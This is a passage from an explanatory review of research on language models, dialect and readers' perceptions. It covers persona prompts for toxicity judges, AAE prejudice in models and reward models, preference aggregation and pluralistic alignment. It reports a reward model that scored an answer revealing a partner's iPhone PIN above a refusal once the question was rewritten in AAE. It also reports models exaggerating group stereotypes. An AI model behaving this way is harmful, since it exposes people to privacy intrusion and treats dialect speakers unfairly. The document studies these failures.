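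The loss of similarity is weaker evidence of stereotyping than this table, because it also depends on the judge's initial rating. Suppose readers in general rate a comment 0.30 and Black readers rate it 0.35, but the judge starts at 0.40. An accurate increase of 0.05 would take the judge to 0.45 and double its error for Black readers. Something like this seems to have happened on offensiveness, where higher ratings mostly took the instruction-tuned judges further from people's answers. On politeness, the judges started far too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so almost any increase helped, even for groups that rate emails as less polite than others do.

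The gains and losses also didn't always divide between majority and minority groups. The prompts improved results for people with only a high-school education and worsened them for people with graduate degrees. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the annotator states their race or age, the instruction-tuned models got worse for all sixteen groups, including White people and men.

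Demographic prompts did better in Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, which used social media posts that annotators had marked as offensive or not. The prompts gave the models each annotator's race and gender. This usually made the models' answers more accurate, including for Asian women and Asian men, but it helped little with Black women or Native American men and made the answers worse for Hispanic women.

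Atil and colleagues found that the models called fewer posts offensive when the prompt described a person. Hispanic women had called 65 percent of their posts offensive, more than any other group, so a general shift towards "not offensive" would hurt accuracy most for them. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, the shift went the other way for several groups. In both cases, a prompt could appear to capture a group's perspective merely because it shifted the judge's labels overall in a direction that happened to match the group's.

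The most accurate method in Atil and colleagues' study used a small classifier, trained on real ratings from each group, to combine the answers to four prompts. A developer using this method therefore still has to recruit people from those groups.

### Estimating a group's average

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, were more optimistic about models as judges, but they asked a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic instead of telling it to be a woman. They asked people the same kind of question and compared both sets of guesses with judgments from members of the group itself. At least 50 women and 50 men had judged each of the 120 comments.

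One estimate from a good model was usually more accurate than one person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. It was also about as accurate as averaging three to five members' own judgments of the comment. A single member can report her own reaction perfectly and still be a poor guide to other women, because they disagree with one another. Amin and colleagues express this as a condition. A model's estimate beats one member's answer when

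(model's bias)² + variance of its estimates < variance among the group's members

Matching three to five people is a low standard, because so few people give an imprecise estimate of a group's view. If 30 percent of women find a comment toxic, a random sample of four women will typically miss that figure by about 23 percentage points, and a sample of 50 by six or seven. The model is useful to someone who can afford only a few annotators, but it can't replace a proper survey.

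A model can also estimate a group's average well without knowing anything particular about the group, because groups agree about most comments. A good estimate for the whole public will be close for women too. Amin and colleagues tested for knowledge of particular groups by asking how the views of men and non-binary people differed from comment to comment. People answered better than most of the models. This result is compatible with Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that automated judges often misrepresent how a group differs from other readers.

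The models' errors grew as the groups became narrower, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. Some of this growth may be an artefact of small samples. The tests used the DICES chatbot conversations, where a narrow group has only a handful of annotators, so the average used as the right answer is unreliable. Errors were also larger for Black annotators than for White ones, which group size can't easily explain because DICES has similar numbers of each.

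Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse, particularly for non-binary people. The written reasoning suggested that this happened because the models stopped estimating how many people would object and started deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Reasoning can help when it focuses on the reader, as it did when Wang, Zhang and colleagues told models to consider how an annotator's profile might affect their interpretation.

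### Prejudice against a dialect

Demographic prompts name a group openly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied what language models do when dialect is the only sign of a writer's group. They gave the models tweets in African American English and Standardized American English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writers. Some of the tweets were matched pairs with the same literal content.

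The models associated AAE writers with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant", although they could describe Black people favourably when asked about them directly. They also matched AAE writers with less prestigious jobs and, in invented criminal trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Preference training made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favourable but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

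Hofmann and colleagues also compared the adjectives with those in surveys going back to the 1930s, and concluded that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. That comparison is shaky because, as Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) point out in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, the people had responded to the name of a racial group, while the models had responded to tweets. People who read the same tweets might also have revealed prejudices that they would hide in a survey. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between AAE and SAE, which used the same models and the same questions.

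A similar prejudice in a reward model could spread, because developers use its scores to train other models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the questions and answers from SAE into AAE, assuming that the better answer would remain better. On average, the reward models picked the better answer four percentage points less often in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

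In one of the errors, someone asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. When the question and answers were in SAE, a reward model correctly scored the refusal higher. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer that gave a PIN higher. Training a chatbot with that reward model could make it less safe for people who write in AAE.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to SAE answers than to their AAE translations, often by a wide margin. Part of this gap may be due to clumsy translation, since AAE speakers had rated one of the two translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 human-written pairs instead, mostly tweets, six reward models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. This test is also limited, because reward models normally score answers to questions and the tweets were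 not answers.

Even when the question was in AAE, all the reward models preferred an answer in SAE, which Mire and colleagues describe as steering the conversation towards SAE. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to answer in SAE whichever dialect the user wrote in. Some AAE speakers would welcome that, but the chatbot would be trained this way without anyone asking them which dialect they prefer.

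### Why one correction would not work

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) used ten reward models to score correct answers to reasoning problems, with each answer written in both SAE and AAE. The models did not mark AAE down by a fixed amount, so developers cannot correct the scores just by adding a fixed amount back.

| Type of problem | Average score for the SAE version minus the AAE version |
|---|---|
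| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Adding 0.43 to every AAE score would remove the gap for algorithms, but it would increase AAE's advantage in planning from 0.14 to 0.57. The differences were small compared with the ordinary variation in scores, and every reward model scored AAE higher on some types of problem and SAE higher on others. Instruction tuning could also reverse the gap. In one model family, the average gap went from 0.41 in favour of SAE to 0.19 in favour of AAE. Elle concludes that reward models are too unstable to correct the dialect gaps left by earlier training.

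Elle's gaps were measured by changing the dialect of the problem while keeping the answer the same. They matter less for preference training, which mostly depends on which of several answers to one question scores higher. If every answer to an AAE question lost 0.43 points, the same answer would still score highest. The gaps would matter more to someone who used the raw scores to compare answers to different users. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is more relevant to preference training because it shows reward models scoring the wrong answer higher.

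Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than fragments found only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate". She takes this as evidence that reward models respond to context rather than to dialect words as such. But the SAE words came partly from mathematics problems, so words like "Calculate" may have scored lower because they don't fit the question, regardless of dialect.

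### What models infer about a speaker

Reward models combine everything about an answer into one score, so researchers have to ask a model about the speaker to find out which social meanings it associates with particular wording. Mühlenbernd gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the dialogues from Solt and colleagues' experiment on exact and approximate numbers, in which Jamie says that a stolen bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

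The human ratings contained ten statistically significant effects of wording and setting, and all three models reproduced the direction of all ten. They did much worse on size, which Mühlenbernd measures with a ratio:

effect size ratio = size of the model's effect ÷ size of the human effect

A ratio of 1 means that the model's effect matches the human one. If "about" lowers people's ratings of Jamie's competence by half a point and a model's by a full point, the ratio is 2. When the models received the same instructions as the human participants, their ratios differed from 1 by an average of 0.39 for GPT-4o mini, 0.54 for Claude and 1.48 for Gemini. Claude exaggerated how much exact numbers improved the speaker's image overall, and Gemini exaggerated nearly everything. GPT-4o mini sometimes understated the effects.

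An exaggerating judge would treat a casual "about" as strong evidence that the speaker is incompetent, where most people would treat it as a slight hint. Mühlenbernd reduced the problem by telling the models to consider several reasons why a speaker might have chosen the wording, which cut Gemini's average error from 1.48 to 0.85 and Claude's from 0.54 to 0.31. Showing the models an example of reasoning about whether an approximate answer suited the situation raised both models' errors, Gemini's to 2.09. Models seem to read too much into the wording when a prompt draws attention to it without also raising doubt about the speaker's motive.

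Nguyen and Rosseel found that models had similarly mixed success in judging spelling variation. They gave twelve models and 217 people born in the United Kingdom pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". Both groups rated how formal the tweet was, how careful the writer was and how old the writer seemed.

The models' average ratings correlated strongly with people's (0.845 for GPT-5), but a model can do well on this measure merely by detecting which tweets have unusual spelling. Nguyen and Rosseel showed this with a program that gave every tweet with unusual spelling a 0 or a 1 and every other tweet a 99 or a 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.717 with people's. A harder test is whether a model predicts how much each change of spelling affects people's ratings. On this test, GPT-5's correlation fell to 0.524 and the program's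 to about zero.

GPT-5 also distinguished less clearly than people did between deliberate and accidental spellings. The table gives the average change in rating, on a 0–100 scale, when a tweet had the unusual spelling.

| Change in spelling | Formality, people | Formality, GPT-5 | Carefulness, people | Carefulness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in place of letters ("l8") | −55.6 | −48.8 | −34.4 | −61.8 |
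| Two letters swapped ("certianly") | −29.7 | −33.2 | −50.1 | −72.0 |

People judged "l8" very informal but only moderately careless, presumably because it seemed deliberate. GPT-5 roughly matched them on formality but judged the writer nearly as careless as someone who had made a typing error. A company that used such a judge to screen customer messages or job applications could mistake a relaxed style for carelessness.

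These results probably overstate how closely the models match people. The prompts marked the word in question and showed both spellings together, as the human participants had seen them. When each prompt contained only one tweet, GPT-5's correlation with people on the effect of spelling dropped from 0.524 to 0.166. In everyday use, an automated judge often has only one version of a text to evaluate.

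The models' answers also varied much less than people's. People's formality ratings of the same tweet typically differed from the average by 17 points, while GPT-5's answers to repeated prompts differed by about 7. Nguyen and Rosseel note that asking one model twenty times is more like asking one person twenty times than like asking twenty people. The models' answers also didn't vary most on the tweets that people disagreed about most, so their variation is a poor guide to where readers disagree.

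### Straattaal in people and models

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested people and models in parallel. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in cities where migrants and their children lived alongside other Dutch speakers. It borrows words, such as "doekoe" (money), from languages including Sranan, which people speak in Suriname.

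The human half of the study had 83 participants. In a timed sorting task, they pressed one of two keys for each word or name on the screen. They were faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira than with names such as Martijn and Laura. On 100-point sliders, they also placed Straattaal 45 points closer than Standard Dutch to "with migration background" and 44 points closer to "negative".

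In the other half, seven models assigned 75 Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names. A score of 1 meant a model always followed the stereotype, and 0 meant it had no overall tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Most models also linked Straattaal with migrants on the sliders, about as strongly as people did.

Linking "doekoe" with Mohamed may be a fair guess about who uses the word, given where the variety came from, just as "pop" is evidence that a speaker is from the Midwest. The link is therefore not necessarily a prejudice. The negative ratings are more worrying because they concern how good the variety is rather than who speaks it.

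Researchers often describe word-assignment tests as revealing a model's implicit attitudes, meaning automatic associations rather than considered opinions. Oldenhof and colleagues doubt this description. When they gave the same task to 40 people, the responses followed the stereotype perfectly in 100 of 160 attempts. The participants had probably noticed that the list contained two kinds of words and sorted them deliberately. If the task doesn't isolate automatic associations in people, there is little reason to think it does in models. It is safer to say that the models produce the association whether or not researchers ask about it directly.

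The study also found that people who used Straattaal rated it about 21 points more favourably, relative to Standard Dutch, than people who didn't, though both groups linked it with migrants about equally strongly. When prompts told the models to answer as a user or a non-user, the gap in favourability was 68 points, more than three times as large. The simulated users even preferred Straattaal to Standard Dutch. As with the prompts about Black annotators and offensiveness, the models got the direction of the group difference right but exaggerated its size.

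The human comparison is rough because it includes only 20 users and 42 non-users. It leaves out the other 21 participants, whose answers about whether they used Straattaal changed between sign-up and the end of the experiment. Some may have first said what they thought would get them into the study, but others may have been unsure. Prompting a model to answer as "a user of Straattaal" treats users and non-users as more clearly separate than these participants' answers suggest.

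## Training a model on readers who disagree

Developers can do preference training without simulated readers by paying real people to choose between answers. But they still have to combine those choices into one score for each answer, which can hide disagreements between readers.

### From choices to scores

Most developers fit a reward model's scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B:

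P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose A 73 percent of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. If 70 percent of choices favour A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Suppose response A begins with "Fa sho", response B begins with "Of course", and readers choose A 70 percent of the time. Two different populations could produce this result. In a torn population, every reader likes both openings and picks A seven times in ten. In a divided population, 70 percent of readers always pick A because it sounds friendlier, and 30 percent always pick B because they find A demeaning. The pooled choices are the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same 0.85 difference in reward between A and B.

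Asking ten people once each can't distinguish torn readers from divided ones, since both populations would produce about seven votes for A. If developers asked the same people again, torn readers would contradict themselves on 42 percent of repeats (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while divided readers never would. Many similar comparisons by the same people could also reveal the split, provided the dataset records who made each choice.

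The next stage of training can turn a majority into near-unanimity. Developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, but they usually add a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty and training reaches its optimum, then

odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^(score difference ÷ β)

A model that was equally likely to produce either answer before training will produce A 70 percent of the time afterward if β is 1. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds in favor of A become about 4,800 to 1. In the divided population, 30 percent of readers would then almost never see the opening they prefer.

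### What choices leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Its example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they badly need.

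The formula scores a mild preference and a strong one the same if people act on them equally consistently. Suppose the 70% of readers in the divided population who prefer "Fa sho" each gain 1 point of satisfaction from it, while the 30% who find it demeaning each lose 10. The average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so "Of course" is better on average, although "Fa sho" gets the higher score.

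With more than two answers, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons of every pair, a reward model ranks answers by how often each one wins on average, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. If three of five annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C, then A comes out on top. But if those two claim to prefer C to A, B comes out on top instead.

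| Answer | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if two annotators misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

Paid annotators seldom have a reason to do this. Members of the public who know that their votes will shape a chatbot might.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some choices favoured helpful answers and others favoured harmless ones. The ranges showed where the two aims conflicted, and penalising answers with uncertain scores made the model much less likely to favour harmful answers to manipulative prompts. If readers disagree about "Fa sho", the same penalty might favour "Of course". But a wide range doesn't prove that readers disagree with one another, because it can also reflect inconsistency in one person's choices.

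### Training on one group's ratings

If pooled ratings favour the majority, developers could instead train on the ratings of one group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with 1,095 participants, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. Many of the prompts were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to be empathetic or to answer as a believer in patriarchy.

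Raters disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases, but the researchers counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Each answer had 3.1 raters on average, and three people choosing at random would disagree 96 percent of the time.

Ratings also differed by gender, politics, ethnicity and age. The table lists every statistically significant difference as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference.

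| What people rated | Groups compared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men with women | 0.82 |
| Stereotypical bias | Men with women | 0.79 |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotional awareness | Black with White participants | 1.44 |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity | Black with White participants | 1.58 |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 with ages 18–30 | 0.59 |

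In the first result, men's odds of calling an answer toxic were 18 percent lower than women's, though Ali and colleagues describe this as men finding the answers "18% less toxic". If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45 percent of similar men would. Neither politics nor ethnicity had a detectable effect on toxicity ratings. The analysis tested 70 differences, so chance alone would make three or four look significant, but most of these seven passed the test easily. Unlike Pei and Jurgens's regression, the analysis also accounted for some people being stricter than others.

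The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

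GPT-4o-mini, not the participants, gave these scores. Black participants had found the same answers more emotionally aware than White participants had, so they may have been responding to qualities that don't raise GPT-4o-mini's scores. A model trained on their ratings could therefore have become more emotionally aware in their judgment while its scores fell. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scores 85 percent of the time, but finding out what Black readers think of the new answers would require having Black readers rate them.

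Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore averages quite different opinions, as one would expect if people vary more within groups than between them.

In a further experiment, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings but combined them in different ways before training.

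| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful safety signal, but averaging the ratings worked about as well, even though it hides disagreement. Keeping every rating also provides more training data. There were 5,475 ratings for 1,761 answers, whereas raters fully agreed on only about 260 answers.

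Majority voting did little better than picking one rater at random, probably because three raters often produce no majority on a five-point scale. The researchers broke ties at random, which made the two methods much the same in those cases. With 20 raters per answer, majority voting might do better. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings when there are only a few, but it doesn't show that the trained models represent minority opinions. A model can become less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standards and still use wording that a minority finds demeaning.

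Training on five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than training on yes-or-no ratings did (0.242 compared with 0.198). Recording how strongly people object may therefore help, although the yes-or-no version also left out every neutral rating.

### When the candidate answers are too alike

Better ways of combining people's choices can't recover a preference they had no chance to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. If the model offers only secular answers to choose from, nobody's choice can reveal a preference for a religious one.

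Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants picked their favourite of four answers. One answer was a model's default, and the researchers prepared the other three to express contrasting or balanced values. The main analysis used two contrasts from research on global values: traditional versus secular values, and concern for security versus self-expression.

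The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 percent of people scored within the models' range. Most people scored near the middle, so many of those outside the range may have differed from the models only slightly.

When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15 percent of the sets of four included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included one that stressed security. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably make the values more varied. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values all at once raised the figures to 60 and 53 percent.

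Models trained on ordinary candidate answers hardly moved towards the values the researchers were trying to teach, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the candidates were deliberately varied answers from one model, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiments show how candidate answers limit what a model can learn, but not whether people would like the trained model.

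The prepared answers differed in content as well as connotation, but the same limit would apply to style. If every candidate answer is in SAE, AAE speakers can't show whether they would welcome an answer in AAE or find it insulting.

Earlier datasets recorded little about the people making the choices. Anthropic released a widely used one in 2022 that drew on 115 annotators but didn't record which of them made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) linked each rating to a profile of one of 1,500 participants, and included samples that matched the British and American populations. But only one person rated the answers to each prompt.

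Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can check whether the same people keep choosing against the majority. That would help to distinguish readers who disagree with each other from readers who are individually undecided. Annotators also explained 44 percent of their choices, so someone who found an answer demeaning could say so.

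### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers who know that readers disagree still have to decide what the model should do about it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three options, each of which handles a contested connotation differently.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. If someone asks whether "Fa sho" is a good way to open a message to customers, the model can explain that some AAE speakers find it relatable and others find it insulting when a company uses it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer. An earlier system needed several models, plus another to combine their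 outputs.

Presenting each reasonable reading works well when the question is about wording, but it doesn't help the model choose its own wording, since an answer can open in only one way. Someone also has to decide which readings are reasonable. If the standard is too loose, the model may give a fringe opinion the same prominence as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

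A steerable model adopts a perspective that someone specifies. A writer could ask it how a draft would sound to older Black readers in Atlanta and revise the draft accordingly. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can flatten a group into a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can respond to an instruction without faithfully representing the intended perspective. For example, Occhipinti and colleagues' prompts moved automated judges further from Black annotators' views on offensiveness.

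A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It helps predict how a panel of readers would react, but is much less useful for choosing what to write. The table shows what would happen in the divided population if nobody found "Of course" demeaning.

| How the model chooses its opening | Readers who get an opening they find demeaning | Readers who get the opening they prefer |
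|---|---|---|
| Always "Fa sho" | 30% | 70% |
| Always "Of course" | 0% | 30% |
| "Fa sho" at random, 70 percent of the time | 21% | 58% |
| Whichever opening the reader asks for | 0% | 100% |

A model that uses each opening in proportion to how many readers prefer it gives fewer readers the opening they want than one that always uses "Fa sho", and it still demeans about a fifth of readers. This happens because the model doesn't match openings to the readers who want them. Letting readers choose solves this when a text has one reader who knows what to ask for, but not when a company sends everyone the same message.

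### Whose reading should count

When all readers get the same wording, some readers' interpretation will prevail over others'. Preference training comes closest to counting all users equally, provided the annotators resemble the users. Its appeal is that nobody at the company has to decide whose reaction is legitimate. But a majority with little at stake can then outvote a minority with much at stake, as in the Pell Grant example. People whom a text portrays may not use the product, in which case their preferences aren't counted. Developers could ask people how strongly they feel and give strong objections more weight, but that would reward exaggeration.

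The group that a text portrays or imitates has a stronger claim than most users to have its reading count, since its members usually know more about how others have used such words and have more to lose from contempt. But members may disagree with each other. Chance and colleagues' Black annotators barely agreed about posts containing the n-word, and AAE speakers disagreed about Basoah's chatbot. A developer who defers to "the community" must therefore choose whom to believe within it, and a vote among members can still override a minority of them. Giving members' objections extra weight avoids the need for a single verdict, but the developer must still decide how much weight is fair.

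Experts can notice things that most readers miss, such as a misplaced habitual "be" or a dogwhistle. But connotation depends on how readers interpret words, and experts can be wrong about that, as when researchers assumed that keyboards suggested men. Ali and colleagues also cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's argument that AI safety draws on too narrow a section of society for its judgements to be legitimate.

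Asking members of the public to deliberate would address the criticism that the range of views is too narrow. Discussion can expose people to experiences they hadn't considered, such as those of a student who needs a Pell Grant. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of American adults proposed and voted on principles that were then used to train a model. According to Anthropic, the values in these principles overlapped by about 50 percent with those in the constitution its staff had written for its model Claude.

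The problem with deliberation is that it changes participants. After they spend an afternoon hearing why "Fa sho" insults some people, their reactions are poor evidence of how it sounds to someone who reads it in a chatbot's answer. They may be well placed to decide what a company should do about a disputed phrase, but ordinary readers' reactions are better evidence of what it connotes.

Deliberation also takes time, and developers can't convene a new group for every phrase. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tests AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. The 746 participants generally preferred the agents to submitting their opinions to a single model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. In separate experiments, an agent had more influence when its instructions made it wordier or less cooperative, so one person's reading could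 prevail for reasons unrelated to its merit.

A sensible way to divide the work would be to ask ordinary readers from several groups what a text suggests to them, ask experts to look for meanings those readers missed, and ask members of the public to deliberate on how to weigh one group's objections against another's convenience. The company would still choose the questions and recruit the participants, so it could influence the outcome without overruling anyone.

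### What the laboratories did in 2026

Leading laboratories gathered more public input in 2026 but kept the final decisions for themselves. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) published in June, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) sees a wide gap in beliefs and priorities between "AI elites" and everyone else, and proposes using public feedback to evaluate AI systems.

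Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and they thank outside reviewers for their feedback. The company has also consulted scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says these talks might inform the constitution, Claude's values and the behaviours the company tests. The talks have mostly been about how to form good character, and the announcement doesn't give a rule for weighing one group's opinion against another's.

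For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each prompt. Researchers had generated three of the four to reflect different opinions. Participants' rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Some of that agreement may reflect the model's earlier training on human preferences. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested and rejected or postponed others. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone where they disagreed.

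Two OpenAI projects in 2026 examined the reasons behind preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) introduces a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so that researchers can study why a crowd preferred one answer. A criterion such as "doesn't imitate the user's dialect" would reveal an objection that can't be seen from the choice alone. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, March 2026) notes the risk that reward models can absorb unintended biases from millions of human judgements. It presents a method for translating a reward model into readable criteria, which could help developers find problems such as a preference for SAE.

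OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that staff from several parts of the company approve the final text. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the public has no vote. The company also says that the document doesn't describe its whole training process, so readers can't tell from it whose choices train the reward models. Users can change the default tone and style, so a reader who dislikes the standard wording can ask for something else.

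## Adapting the wording to the reader

A chatbot could also change its style without waiting for a request. If the same words suggest different things to different readers, it seems natural for a model to write to each reader in that reader's own language variety. The argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. What a text connotes depends on the reader's experience of the variety it uses.
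2. Readers welcome text in their own variety.
3. Models can write that variety well.
4. A system can tell which variety a reader uses.
5. A model should therefore write to each reader in that reader's own variety.

There is good evidence for the first premise, but the next three are all doubtful.

### Whether readers welcome their own variety

The 498 AAE speakers who took Basoah's quiz were half of a larger experiment. The other half were 487 LGBTQ+ participants who used Queer slang, which draws heavily on the language of drag performers and on AAE. In this within-subjects design, each participant compared a simulated SAE assistant with one that used their group's own variety, so someone who distrusts all AI doesn't distort the result.

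The quiz was deliberately hard, with questions about details that viewers of the videos tend to miss. For each question, participants could use the assistant's response or work out the answer themselves. Basoah and colleagues withheld the answers the assistant was supposedly suggesting, so participants could judge it only by its manner. The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which participants used the assistant's response.

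They compared the two assistants using the effect size d, which expresses an average difference relative to how much people vary. Several versions of d exist, and the one that best fits the study's reported p-values is:

d = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

Suppose people trust the SAE assistant 0.2 points more on average, and each person's difference is typically about one point away from that average. Then d is 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small.

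| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher for SAE (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Higher for SAE (0.19) | No significant difference (0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher for SAE (0.20) | No significant difference (0.07) |
| Frustration | Lower for SAE (0.21) | Lower for SAE (0.25) |
| Social presence (feeling connected to the assistant) | No significant difference (0.05) | Higher for slang (0.23) |
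| Overall preference | For SAE (0.44) | No significant difference (0.01) |

The paper's abstract says both groups relied more on the SAE assistant, but among Queer slang speakers the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Even where the effects are significant, a large minority of people have the opposite preference. If individual differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.19 means that about 58 percent of AAE speakers trusted the SAE assistant more and 42 percent the AAE assistant. For a choice between two assistants, a d of 0.44 corresponds to about 70 percent choosing SAE.

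Queer slang speakers split almost evenly in their choice of assistant. They could have been divided or indifferent, but their comments suggest that many had definite opinions. The researchers tagged 156 comments about the slang assistant as expressing positive emotions and 40 as expressing negative ones. One participant enjoyed "being called diva", while another thought the assistant was mocking LGBT people.

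AAE speakers mostly praised the SAE assistant for being easy to understand (78 comments) and formal (58). They called the AAE assistant disrespectful in only about seven comments, and said it resonated with them in 44. So most who preferred SAE seem to have done so because it was clearer or better suited to a quiz, not because they felt insulted by the AAE assistant. An assistant that satisfies users less is a worse product, but lower satisfaction alone isn't a representational harm.

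Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because people often learn AAE at home as a first language but usually pick up Queer slang later. But the scripts also differed, since the AAE lines drew on examples from interviews and tweets, while the slang lines imitated celebrities such as RuPaul. A drag performer's style is already an act, so a chatbot that borrows it may seem less presumptuous.

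The scripting limits the results in another way. The questions were in SAE and participants answered by choosing options, so the assistant introduced a dialect nobody in the conversation had used. An AAE reply to someone who has just written in AAE might come across differently. The figures also leave out about 99 AAE speakers who failed a check on whether the assistant used the dialect successfully. If some of them failed because they found the imitation poor, the full sample might have liked the AAE assistant even less.

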